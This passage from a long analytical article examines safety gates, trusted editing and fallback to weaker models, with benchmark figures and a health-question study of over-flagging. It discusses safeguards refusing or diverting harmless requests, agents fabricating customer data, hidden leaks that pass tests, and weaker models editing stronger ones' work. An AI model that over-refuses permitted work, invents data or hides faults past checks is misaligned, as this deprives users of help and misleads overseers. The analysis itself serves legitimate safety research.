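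| Model and setting | Success without gate | Success with gate | Safe success without gate | Safe success with gate | Tokens with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8× |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.6× |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 2.2× |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.0× |

The gate at least doubled the amount of text processed, partly because of the added planner, and almost no successes became safe. Sah and colleagues attribute this mainly to agents that cannot find a permitted alternative after a block. That seems to be only part of the explanation, because the agents in their data did badly even when nothing blocked them. Conversations with neither a rejection nor a technical error succeeded 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for those with a rejection but no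 technical error.

The gate also seems to have missed the most common violation. In 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's shop conversations, the agent used invented data, for example by looking up "John Doe" when a customer declined to identify himself. But the verifier had instructions to approve every search for a customer's identity. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) notes that nobody has independently replicated the study and rates the certainty of its main finding as very low.

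A gate with exact rules did much better. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) wrote customer service rules in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and compared each proposed action with trusted records. Five Qwen models carried out at least 33 forbidden actions without the gate and none with it. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the gate only blocked actions, and to 70.9% when it also gave the reason, a drop small enough to be chance. Agents given the reason later met the missing requirement and completed only 9.1% of the denied actions, compared with 5.5% when no reason was given.

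Sankar and colleagues also had a program search for repairs without using a language model. For a denied action with details $x$, it looks for nearby details $x'$ that satisfy two conditions:

$$\text{the edit preserves the user's intent} \;\land\; \text{the rules allow } x'.$$

For example, if an account has used 60 units of a 100-unit budget, the program can reduce a proposed spend from 70 units to 40, provided the task permits a smaller amount. It returns a repair only with a proof that the repair complies with the rules.

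Of 1,613 denials, 252 resulted from wrong details, the kind of fault such an edit can fix. The program found a proved repair for 88 of those, typically in 2 milliseconds. The other 1,361 denials needed a different tool, an earlier step, the customer's approval or no action. The search ran after the conversations had ended, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would have done better with the repairs.

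Exact rules are also fast to apply. *NOMOS* (2026) compared a rule-based gate, which took about 3 millionths of a second per decision, with a language model that made 347 judgements over 250 simulated conversations. Task success didn't differ significantly in the main comparison. When a local model served as the verifier, the share of tasks solved in all five attempts was 16 percentage points lower than with the rule-based gate.

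Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, trained a guardrail that supplies a safe action itself instead of asking the agent to revise. It learns to estimate

$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\, \min_{t \ge 0}\, \ell(s_t),$$

where $z$ is the agent's current picture of the world, $\pi$ is a way of acting from then on, and $\ell(s_t)$ is the distance from failure at time $t$. A negative $V$ means that failure is unavoidable whatever the agent does. The guardrail steps in when the agent's next action would lead there. It steered agents away from collisions and bankruptcy in simulated driving and online shopping while preserving task performance. Like the Simplex architecture, it needs a measurable form of failure, such as an empty bank account.

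Other systems edit the agent's written reasoning before it chooses an action. *MirrorGuard* (2026) instructs a corrector to copy safe thoughts word for word and rewrite unsafe ones. *AgentBoundary* (2026) uses a similar method but claims no formal guarantee, because a changed thought can alter every later action.

### Can a weaker model repair what it could not have written?

Trusted editing depends on the idea that removing a fault can take less skill than writing the rest of the work. Ji and colleagues' results partly support it. Their corrector with 7 billion parameters made GPT-4's answers more harmless, while GPT-4's scores rose by only 0.1% on mathematics problems and 1.9% on programming problems. A model that size was far weaker than GPT-4 at both, so it must have left most of GPT-4's solutions alone, which an editor needs to do to preserve the stronger model's work. But the tests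 didn't include faults that GPT-4 had deliberately hidden.

Research on repairing programs shows that it helps if the draft is nearly right and the fault is in one place. In *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026), which tested 27 small programs for specialised AI chips, a single repair run fixed 18, while three fresh attempts solved 11. *Solvita* (2026) compared small patches with complete rewrites on competitive programming problems, allowing up to eight rounds of each. On one benchmark, GPT-5.4 solved 82.4% of problems with patches and 75.8% with rewrites. The rewrites often broke parts that had worked.

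Clear feedback matters too. *Fix, Not Just Resample* (2026) used error messages from Lean to repair mathematical proofs and found that repair beat fresh attempts when both had the same amount of time. Nearly all the gain came from the first repair. Tests can also protect the good parts of a draft. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) trained a repair model, giving no reward for any fix that failed a test the original program had passed.

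A clear rule defines a correct repair. Of the 88 proved repairs in Sankar and colleagues' study, 64 simply sent a refund to the original payment method. No comparable rule exists for removing the danger from a laboratory procedure, so an editor that doesn't understand the chemistry could delete an alarming sentence and keep the dangerous step.

Scattered faults are much harder to repair. *Characterizing Multi-Hunk Patches* (2025) tested five language models on bugs that required changes in several places, and none could fix the most scattered ones by itself. Full coding agents do better, but *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that they also succeeded less often as the necessary changes became more spread out. Their overall success rates ranged from 27% to 93%, and failed repairs used 33–440% more input tokens than successful ones. A leak split across several innocent-looking functions in the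 backup program would be this kind of fault.

Repair also suits weak editors less well than strong ones. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared models repairing their own programs with models starting again, and repair became more competitive as the models became more capable. The faults of strong models may also be harder to fix with simple edits. Sankar and colleagues' program repaired 32 of the smallest Qwen model's 86 faults in the details of an action, but none of the largest model's six. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, but such a pattern would matter because developers would mostly use trusted editing on strong models.

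### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

In *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, Jha (2026) shows that whether repair looks effective depends on the alternative. Starting from 177 failed programs, Jha gave the same model 16 attempts at each of three tasks: replacing the lines that looked most suspicious from the test results, replacing an equally long passage elsewhere, and writing a new program. The new programs passed 10.1% of the time, compared with 4.4% for edits to the suspicious lines. Edits elsewhere passed even less often, though the evidence that location mattered was only suggestive.

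An edit used about 22 tokens and a new program about 371, so comparing them at equal numbers of attempts favours rewriting. But even 16 edits, which together used slightly fewer tokens than one new program, solved only 6.8% of the cases. Almost half the edits reproduced the deleted lines exactly.

This seems to contradict the successes of program repair, but Jha's editor only filled a gap in the code and was given no error message, so the result is stronger evidence against that narrow form of editing than against an editor that is told what is wrong. Jha also found that, in a larger set of 488 failed programs, 212 passed every test that a repair system would normally be given. A backup program with a hidden leak could likewise pass every test of whether it restores the records.

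None of these programming experiments used drafts that a safety check had flagged. To find out whether editing or replacement is better for flagged work, a developer would have to keep the following the same for both:

- **Drafts:** the same flagged work, including false positives and drafts with hidden faults.
- **Model:** the same safer model as editor and as fallback.
- **Information:** the same request, reason for the flag and tests.
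- **Budget:** the same number of attempts in one comparison and the same number of tokens in another.
- **Final check:** the same check on the result, and the same response if it fails. Sah and colleagues' system accepted the last proposal after three rejections, whereas a stricter system would block it.
- **Scoring:** separate measures of harm and usefulness, using tests that neither method has seen.

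The comparison should also include a version in which the fallback model reads the draft but writes its own answer. If this version did as well as editing, the benefit would come from the primary model's ideas, and the developer would have little reason to keep the draft's wording.

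## How much usefulness is lost

Editing a rejected draft is worth the extra risk only if replacing the draft would lose a lot of usefulness. Across a whole system, the usefulness loss is

$$s\,(g + h),$$

where $s$ is the substitution rate and $g$ is the gap between the two models' scores on the flagged cases, with each model working alone from the start. The handover cost, $h$, is whatever else a typical substitution loses because one model has to take over from another. It is negative if the primary model's unfinished work helps the fallback model.

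Suppose a check flags 20% of tasks. On those tasks, the primary model would have solved 90% and the fallback model 75%, but taking over midway lowers the fallback model's success rate to 70%. The overall success rate therefore falls by 0.2 × (15 + 5) = 4 percentage points.

### Why the average gap gives the wrong answer

Developers usually publish each model's score on a whole benchmark, so it is tempting to use the gap between those scores as $g$. Suppose the primary model solves 90 of 100 tasks, the fallback model solves 80, and the check flags 20. The average gap of 10 points predicts a loss of 2 tasks. But the same totals fit very different losses, even if the handover costs nothing:

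| Where the fallback model does worse | Flagged tasks solved, of 20 (primary / fallback) | Other tasks solved, of 80 (primary / fallback) | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally everywhere | 18 / 16 | 72 / 64 | 2 |
| Only on flagged tasks | 18 / 8 | 72 / 72 | 10 |
| Only on other tasks | 18 / 18 | 72 / 62 | 0 |

Anthropic's cyber check is meant to flag work at which Fable 5 would be dangerously good, and Opus 4.8 is often much worse at that work. This makes Opus 4.8 safer in an attacker's hands, but also less useful to a defender doing something similar. When a check flags a question like "What is protein?", almost no usefulness is lost, because both models can answer it.

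On health questions, the gap between the models can grow with difficulty. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 scored 62.7 on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, and Opus 4.8 scored 59.3. On HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians, the scores were 66.0 and 56.9. The person asking about ovarian cancer therefore probably loses less from the substitution than a doctor with a difficult case would.

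Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, so the difference between their scores shows what the checks and the fallback cost. Anthropic published scores for both on several benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Average gap (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8) | Loss (Mythos 5 − Fable 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% | 11.1 | 0.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95.0% | 88.6% | 6.9 | 0.5 |
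| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% | 1.6 | 0.0 |

The SWE-bench tests involve changing real software projects, Terminal-Bench involves command-line tasks, and OSWorld involves using ordinary desktop programs. SWE-bench Pro has twice the average gap of Terminal-Bench but less than a tenth of the loss, probably because the checks are triggered less often on SWE-bench Pro, which the average gap doesn't measure.

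When the check flags every task, the average gap between the two models is the right measure of the loss. In ProgramBench, a model must rebuild a program from its compiled file, and Fable 5's cyber check blocks this whole category of task. Mythos 5 scored 84–93% on ProgramBench, depending on the number of working sessions allowed, and Opus 4.8 scored 79–88%. Substitution therefore loses about 5 points, not counting any loss from the handover itself.

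### Terminal-Bench with and without the checks

Terminal-Bench 2.1 is the most informative case because Anthropic also published the substitution rate. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials. With the average gap, the formula predicts a loss of

$$0.209 \times (88.0 - 82.7) = 1.1 \text{ points},$$

but the observed loss is 88.0 − 84.3 = 3.7 points. Dividing 3.7 by 0.209 gives a loss of 17.7 points per trial that fell back, more than three times the average gap.

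The test conditions match, as a fair comparison requires. Anthropic ran all three models at the same effort setting with mini-SWE-agent, the software that passes the model's commands to the computer. It gave Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 five attempts at each of the 89 tasks, or 445 trials per model. If Fable 5 also had 445 trials, then 93 of them fell back, and the system solved about 16 fewer than Mythos 5 did, compared with about 5 fewer expected from the average gap.

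Comparing scores from different set-ups would be misleading. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists Fable 5 at 83.8% with one agent program, Claude Code, and at 80.5% with another, Terminus 2. Subtracting the Terminus 2 score from Mythos 5's 88.0% would make the loss look twice as large as it is. Even with the same agent program and effort setting, GPT-5.5 scored 81% when the benchmark's maintainers ran it and 83% when Anthropic did.

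One explanation for the larger loss is that the flagged tasks were unrepresentative. If the handover itself caused no loss, the gap between the two models would have to be 17.7 points on the flagged trials and about 2 points on the rest. A difference that large is plausible for security-related work, since Mythos 5 led Opus 4.8 by 18.5 points in crashing OSS-Fuzz targets.

The handover itself may also explain the extra loss. If the flagged tasks were typical, the handover would have to lower scores on them by 12.4 points beyond the ordinary gap between the two models. Opus 4.8 doesn't receive Fable 5's reasoning and may take over with little time left, and Anthropic describes earlier versions of Terminal-Bench, including the one used here, as very sensitive to time limits. But Opus 4.8 also gets the files and the record of completed commands, which should save it work. A 12.4-point drop therefore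 seems too large for the handover to be the whole explanation.

The difference could also be noise. If each trial is treated as an independent coin toss, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 2.3 points. The true loss could then be anything from zero to about 8 points, which includes the predicted 1.1. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, suggests a similar amount of noise. Across 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, it found standard deviations above 1.5 points between repeated passes through the benchmark, even with the models' randomness setting at zero. Each pass covers 500 tasks, close to Anthropic's 445 trials. The difference between two scores that each vary by 1.5 points has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points.

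A newer test makes it more likely that the loss is real. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1's 60.9%, and each score had a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points. Fable 5 also scored lower than Mythos 5, at 42% compared with 45%. Opus 5, one of Fable 5.1's fallback models, scored 52.3%. If the gap between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were the same on flagged tasks as on the whole test, Fable 5.1 would have to fall back in 59% of trials to lose 5.1 points. Anthropic didn't publish the fallback rate with these scores. The rate may be high because the test includes computational biology, but fewer fallbacks could produce the same loss if the gap is larger on flagged tasks.

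Substitution thus probably reduces Terminal-Bench scores, but it is much less certain that the loss on version 2.1 is larger than the average-gap prediction. If it is, unrepresentative tasks are the most likely main cause. Anthropic could test this without new runs, because Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 both attempted the tasks on which Fable 5 fell back. Their scores on those tasks alone would give $g$, and the rest of the loss would come from the handover and noise.

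### What two scores from one run reveal

Outside testers can't run Fable with its checks off, but they can separate out the tasks that used a fallback. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a report by the model evaluation company Vals AI, covers tests with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as the fallback models. Vals AI scored each benchmark normally, then again with every task that used a fallback counted as a failure. The difference between the two scores shows how many of those tasks the system solved.

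On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the score falls from 85.02% to 79.03% when the assisted tasks count as failures. On SRE Bench, which is named after site reliability engineering (the work of keeping online services running), it falls from 22.90% to 10.69%. The numbers of solved tasks below follow from those percentages:

| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks solved | 227 of 267 | 60 of 262 |
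| Solved when assisted tasks count as failures | 211 of 267 | 28 of 262 |
| Assisted tasks solved | 16 of 23 (70%) | 32 of 195 (16%) |
| Unassisted tasks solved | 211 of 244 (86%) | 28 of 67 (42%) |

This calculation assumes that every task counts equally toward each score, with no partial credit. The four percentages support this assumption because each converts almost exactly to a whole number of tasks.

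Success on SRE Bench was 42% on unassisted tasks and 16% on tasks assisted by the fallback. The difference can't be attributed to the fallback alone, because the two groups contain different tasks and the assisted ones may be harder. Isolating the fallback's effect would require running the same 195 tasks on Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser checks.

The counts still limit how large the loss can be. On Terminal-Bench, the system failed only 7 assisted tasks, so substitution lost at most 2.6 points, the loss if Fable 5.1 would have solved all 7. On SRE Bench, the system failed 163 assisted tasks, so the limit is 62 points, which is too high to be useful. If the assisted tasks were no harder than the others, Fable 5.1 would have solved about 81 of them, compared with the 32 the system solved, and the loss would be about 19 points.

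The same problem affects Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks for AI agents. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, while the system passed 17.6% of the tasks its checks diverted to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 on its own passed 15.8% of all tasks. The diverted tasks may have been easier for Opus 4.8 than the average task, or Fable 5's early work may have helped, in which case Opus 4.8 would do better taking over a task than starting it.

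### A stricter check, before and after

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after withdrawing it, it added a new cybersecurity check. Anthropic warned that the check would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the model's results on Mercor's own benchmarks before and after the change.

| Test | June launch | Re-release | Change in points |
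|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE: Integration | 61.33% | 59.33% | −2.0 |
| APEX-SWE: Observability | 69.67% | 50.33% | −19.3 |
| APEX-Agents | 43.6% | 43.3% | −0.3 |

APEX-SWE covers software work. In its Observability tasks, the model must find faults using records like those a running service produces. APEX-Agents covers professional services and is a useful control, because Fable 5's score there should also have fallen if the model had become worse in general.

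Mercor suggests that the re-released model struggles with diagnosis rather than construction. A simpler explanation is that diagnosis triggers the new check more often, so Opus 4.8 does more of that work. Diagnosis can involve searching a live system's records for a weak point, which can look like the start of an attack. SRE Bench, where checks intervened on 74% of tasks, seems to involve similar work.

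Mercor doesn't report how often answers were substituted, but the size of the drop implies a minimum rate. Each substitution can turn at most one solved task into a failure, so if the new check caused the whole Observability drop, it must have led to substitutions on at least 19% of those tasks. The overall APEX-SWE score fell from about 65.5% to 54.8%, roughly halfway to the 45.3% that Opus 4.8 scored alone. Fable 5 already had a cyber check in June, so this drop measures only the additional loss from the stricter check.

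Losses like these look small when averaged over all users. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards would trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. If each of those sessions lost 17.7 points, as the Terminal-Bench trials that fell back seem to have, the average loss over all sessions would be less than 0.9 points. An engineer who diagnoses faults all day could lose twenty times as much, while a consultant might notice no difference.

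### Work stopped midway

LatchBio, a company that makes data-analysis software for biologists, ran Fable 5.1 on its benchmarks 10,552 times. The checks blocked every long task and nearly all tasks on the therapeutics and biosecurity benchmarks. On one therapeutics benchmark, the model answered only 7 of 100 tasks.

Most biosecurity refusals came almost immediately, which suggests that a check on the request caused them. On the other benchmarks, most came after the model had started its analysis. In a typical case, the model had run 4 commands and written about 1,900 tokens (words or parts of words) of output and 500 of reasoning before the block. In 40% of these cases, it had opened a data file in a format common in single-cell biology. LatchBio therefore recommends enabling a fallback model to avoid losing progress.

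The agent program also affected how often the checks blocked a run. On a spatial biology benchmark, they blocked 49.3% of runs with a program called Pi and 16.8% with Claude Code. Switching agent programs can therefore change how often answers are substituted, and so how much usefulness is lost, even when both models and the tasks stay the same.

LatchBio's examples also show what a biologist might lose when Opus 5 takes over. One task was to count the large structural changes in a person's genome. The analysis tool counted changes of 20 or more DNA letters by default, but the task required at least 50. Fable 5.1 corrected the setting and Opus 5 didn't. In another task, several samples came from the same people at different times. Opus 5 treated them as independent and got the wrong answer. A user could easily miss either mistake, because the analysis still produces a result.

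These examples come from tasks that Fable 5.1 finished, so they don't measure the gap on flagged tasks. LatchBio also found the overall gap hard to measure, because the refusals left fewer tasks to compare and the remaining ones differed in difficulty.

### Delay and token costs

A benchmark score leaves out some of the drawbacks of a handover, such as the extra wait. Programs that submit requests in batches can wait especially long, because Anthropic doesn't offer automatic fallback for them. The developer has to collect the refused items and submit them again.

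The developer may also pay twice, because if a check stops an answer partway, Anthropic charges for the input and the output already written, and then for the fallback model's work. At Fable 5.1's price of $50 per million output tokens, the roughly 2,400 tokens in LatchBio's typical interrupted analysis cost about 12 cents, plus the input. Without streaming, the developer pays for this text even though neither the user nor the fallback model receives it.

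When the check blocks a request before any output, Anthropic charges for the refusal if the subject is biology, frontier AI development or extracting the model's reasoning, but not if it is hacking or general harms. The charge is meant to discourage people from probing its safeguards on a large scale, and Anthropic says false positives are rare in the areas where it applies. A biologist whose harmless request triggers the check therefore pays for the refusal as well as for the fallback model's answer.

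Switching models could also be expensive in long conversations. Anthropic can store a model's processing of the conversation in a prompt cache and reuse it on the next turn. Reading from the cache costs a tenth of the normal input price, and writing to it costs 1.25 times the normal price. A fallback model can't use the primary model's cache, so on its first turn it would have to process the history and write it to its own cache, which would cost 12.5 times as much as reading the history from that cache. Anthropic refunds this extra cost in most cases, but not for batches or after a refusal by Claude Haiku 5.5, one of its smaller models.

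### Substitution compared with refusal

Refusing every flagged case would lower the system's score by $s \times a$, where $a$ is the primary model's score on those cases. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% overall. If it did equally well on the flagged trials, refusing them would lose 0.209 × 88.0 = 18.4 points, about five times the 3.7 points that substitution lost.

Vals AI's figures measure the benefit more directly, because a refused task would count as a failure. Substitution added 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and 12.2 on SRE Bench, where assisted tasks account for more than half of all successes. The benefit was much smaller on two legal benchmarks, at 0.8 and 1.0 points, because a system that rarely substitutes has little to recover. (For Fable 5, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) names Terminal-Bench and three tests of academic knowledge as the benchmarks the fallback mainly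 affected.)

A wrong answer and a refusal count equally in these scores, but a wrong answer can do more harm. An engineer can lose hours following a wrong diagnosis, whereas after a refusal they at least know to look elsewhere. On SRE Bench, the system solved 32 assisted tasks and failed 163, so substitution was better than refusal only if a failure did less than a fifth as much harm as a success did good. On Terminal-Bench, with 16 successes and 7 failures, substitution was better as long as a failure did no more than twice as much harm as a success did good. Failures do less harm when the user can easily test the result, as programmers often can.

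The results also affect when a system should switch to the fallback model. The earlier worked example assumed that a fallback answer is worth 0.8 of a primary one. This matches Vals AI's Terminal-Bench results, where the success rate on assisted tasks was 0.80 of the rate on unassisted ones. On SRE Bench the ratio was only 0.39, though harder tasks may explain part of the difference. If the true value were 0.39, the system in the example should deliver the primary model's answer up to a risk of 0.068% instead of 0.022%, and refuse above 0.39% instead of 0.8%. Substitution would still be best between those limits, but the range would be much narrower.

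## Substitutions that were not needed

The weaker model's less useful answers are a problem when the request was harmless, but not when it came from an attacker, since the system is designed to divert attackers' requests. If real danger is rare, nearly every flagged request is harmless.

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a check catches 95% of the harmful requests while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, the check would flag these:

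| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are correct, which is fewer than 1 in 100. In general, if a share $b$ of requests is harmful, and the check flags a share $c$ of the harmful requests and a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{bc}{bc + (1-b)f}.$$

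Catching all 100 harmful requests would raise the share of correct flags only slightly, to 0.99%. Lowering $f$ from 1% to 0.1% would help much more, raising it to about 9%. For half of the flags to be correct, the check could flag only about 1 in 10,500 harmless requests.

A second check on the flagged requests can also reduce unneeded substitutions. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, about 90 harmful and 100 harmless requests would stay flagged, so nearly half the flags would be correct. In practice the mistakes overlap, because the same alarming words can cause both checks to flag a harmless request.

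A check can be worth having even if 99% of the requests it flags are harmless. In a million requests, this one flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones, along with 9,999 harmless ones. Whether it is worth using depends on what happens to those harmless requests.

### Five hundred health questions

Real checks flag some subjects far more often than others, unlike the example, which gives every harmless request the same 1% chance of a flag. Adiniaev and colleagues measured how often health questions were flagged. They took the first 500 unique questions, in alphabetical order, from the 3,173 in HealthSearchQA and typed each one by hand into Fable 5 once, in a new conversation with default settings. They didn't have time for the full set because the model was available for only four days, from 9 to 12 June, before Anthropic withdrew it.

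Two reviewers independently recorded whether a switch notice appeared before any answer text. They agreed on 474 of the 500 responses, and a third reviewer settled the other 26. The check sent 243 questions (48.6%, give or take about 4 points) to the fallback model and cut off 21 more answers partway through. Anthropic's launch figure of under 5% isn't directly comparable, because it counts sessions on all subjects.

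The rate varied widely between medical fields:

| Field | Sent to the fallback model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 32 of 36 | 89% |
| Reproduction and pregnancy | 23 of 29 | 79% |
| Infectious disease | 34 of 50 | 68% |
| Other or general | 95 of 223 | 43% |
| Muscles, bones and joints | 6 of 19 | 32% |
| Ear, nose, throat and eyes | 9 of 33 | 27% |
| Mental and behavioural health | 5 of 19 | 26% |

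Some of these groups are too small to rank against each other. The true rate for mental health, for example, could be anywhere from 12% to 49%.

Flag rates also varied by type of question. The check flagged 63% of questions about prognosis or severity and 50% of questions asking what something is, but only 1 of the 55 about diagnosis or treatment. It flagged all 10 questions containing "spread", 21 of the 22 containing "survive" and 27 of the 30 containing "cancer". Fable 5 fully answered "Can high blood pressure cause blue lips?" but the check sent "Can low blood pressure cause blue lips?" to Opus 4.8, though neither answer seems likely to help anyone build a weapon.

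The check seems to react to vocabulary more than to purpose, but the study can't establish that. Questions about treatment rarely name a disease the way questions about survival do, so the effects of wording and subject are mixed. Separating them would require submitting the same question in different words.

Adiniaev and colleagues also put the 500 questions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which declines a question instead of passing it to another model.

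| | Gemini answered | Gemini declined |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's check sent it to the fallback model | 218 | 25 |
| Fable 5's check did not | 187 | 70 |

If Fable's check and Gemini had picked questions independently, about 46 questions would have been both flagged by the check and declined by Gemini. Only 25 were, so Gemini was less likely to decline a question if Fable's check had flagged it. Two systems that were both detecting dangerous questions should have overlapped more than chance, so at least one was probably reacting to something else. For instance, Gemini may have been avoiding medical advice, which has little to do with weapons. The comparison is loose because the researchers used Gemini through its API and did so a few days later.

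### How far the health study can be trusted

Alphabetical order is a poor way to sample these questions, because their opening words often determine their type. Questions about prognosis or severity made up 32% of the sample but only 13% of the full benchmark. But when Adiniaev and colleagues reweighted the results to match the full benchmark, the rate was 48.8% by question type and 47.5% by medical field, so the sampling probably didn't distort the overall rate much.

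Nobody independently judged whether the questions were harmless, but the researchers labelled 73 of them as sensitive, for example because they concerned an emergency, a child or mental health. Even if all 73 were dangerous and the check had flagged every one, it would still have flagged 170 of the other 427, or 40%. Safeguards also cut Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93% to 56%, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, so they must have kept Fable 5 from answering at least 37% of those questions.

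The study's most important gap is that the researchers didn't record what Opus 4.8 then answered, so it shows how often the system switched models but not how much this harmed users. The substitutions did little harm if Opus 4.8 answered all 243 questions well, but left users much worse off if it refused many of them. Anthropic has also since replaced the check that the study describes.

### Why Anthropic flagged harmless requests on purpose

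Many of these flags were deliberate. Anthropic sorts requests into four kinds: clearly harmful, useful for either attack or defence, probably harmless, and clearly harmless. Its checks are meant to block the first two kinds and, as a safety margin, some of the third.

A margin makes sense because a check's scores are imprecise. Suppose requests with a true danger of 60 or more out of 100 are harmful, but the check's score can be wrong by up to 10 points. With a threshold of 60, the check would miss a harmful request that it scored at 55. With a threshold of 50, it would catch every harmful request but also flag some harmless ones whose true danger was as low as 40. The less a developer knows about a check's errors, the wider the margin has to be. A margin also limits what someone can reach by getting slightly past the check, usually to material that is probably harmless.

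Anthropic made the margin so wide in order to release Fable 5 sooner. It released the model on 9 June and the narrower biology check on 6 August. Excluding the period when the model was withdrawn, users had Fable 5 for about 40 days more than if Anthropic had waited for the narrower check. Programmers gained a stronger model in that time. Biologists could still use Opus 4.8, as they could before the launch, so the flags did them little harm compared with not launching.

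That defence only works for a temporary margin, since the comparison with a delayed launch becomes less relevant each month. It is also weaker for the additional cyber check that Anthropic introduced on 1 July, after the US government restricted Fable 5 over a reported way around its safeguards. Anthropic's own tests found that Opus 4.8 and several other weaker models could find the same software flaws that the report described. Sending those requests to Opus 4.8 therefore gained almost nothing, and the check flags more harmless coding. The check may still make it harder to reach more dangerous abilities.

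### The August retraining

Anthropic trains its biology check using written rules about what to block and allow, which it calls a constitution. For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the check. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

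If the new check still catches everything it should, about 85% of biology fallbacks at launch were unnecessary by Anthropic's current standard. The same reduction would have cut the fallbacks in the health study from 243 to about 36, or 7% of the questions. The real number could be lower, because everyday health questions were a main target of the update.

But any check can produce fewer false positives by flagging less, so the 85% is an improvement only if the check didn't start missing more harmful requests. Anthropic said it had verified that the check would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no figure for missed cases. It's also unclear which requests the 85% covers. In August, Anthropic counted all biology-related fallbacks, but its *Made with Fable 5.1* applies the figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Under the second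 description, the figure doesn't cover professional work.

The update left the block on virology, toxicology and molecular design in place. In these fields, harmless and harmful work can look identical. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom components that make blood pressure drop sharply. Better rules can't separate harmless requests from harmful ones if the text is the same.

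Anthropic reported a similar improvement in cybersecurity with Fable 5.1, which had about 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session than under the previous checks. Part of that drop came from Anthropic letting Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities, a task the company used to block. This change helps users, but it doesn't show that the check has become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

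### Are false positives cheap enough to tolerate?

The main defence of a broad check is that substitution makes its mistakes cheap. If the fallback model's answer is worth a share $v$ of the primary model's, an unnecessary substitution loses $1-v$ of an answer, while an unnecessary refusal loses all of it. For the same total loss, a developer can therefore make

$$\frac{1}{1-v}$$

times as many false positives with substitution as with refusal. With $v = 0.8$, that is five times as many. In the opening example, the check makes about 105 false positives for every harmful request it catches. If it refused them all, each catch would cost users 105 good answers. With substitution, each catch would cost the equivalent of 21.

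The strength of this argument depends on the subject. The table below takes $v$ as Opus 5's benchmark score divided by Fable 5.1's:

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | $v$ | Substitutions that lose as much as one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (academic questions) | 65.0% | 63.6% | 0.98 | 46 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 55.8% | 52.3% | 0.94 | 16 |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 31.4% | 26.9% | 0.86 | 7 |
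| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific research) | 52.6% | 29.0% | 0.55 | 2 |

On academic questions, false positives are almost free. On command-line tasks, they may even have helped some users of the older Fable 5, which scored 42.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 52.3% for Opus 5. (The flag on "What is protein?" didn't last: Understanding AI got a normal answer from Fable 5 within a day or two.)

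On scientific research, an unnecessary substitution loses about half as much as a refusal. The true gap between the models may be larger, because Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 with its checks on, so an Opus model may have written some of the scored answers. The scores are also averages over whole tests, and the gap on flagged tasks could be different. In blind comparisons that Anthropic described at launch, its scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. A researcher who wants an idea that only the stronger model would produce loses nearly as much from a substitution as from a refusal.

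Substitution makes each false positive less harmful to users, which can also encourage a developer to flag more requests. If each false positive does a fifth as much harm but there are five times as many, users as a whole lose as much as before. They benefit only if the broader check also catches more dangerous requests.

### Why some professions bear most of the cost

An average false positive rate also doesn't show whose requests are flagged. Suppose 10,000 of the million requests in the opening example, or 1%, are harmless requests from biologists and security researchers, and the check flags half of them. Those 5,000 flags are about half of all false positives. The remaining 4,999 are spread over 989,900 other harmless requests, a rate of about 0.5%, so a harmless request from these professionals is about 100 times as likely to be flagged as one from anyone else.

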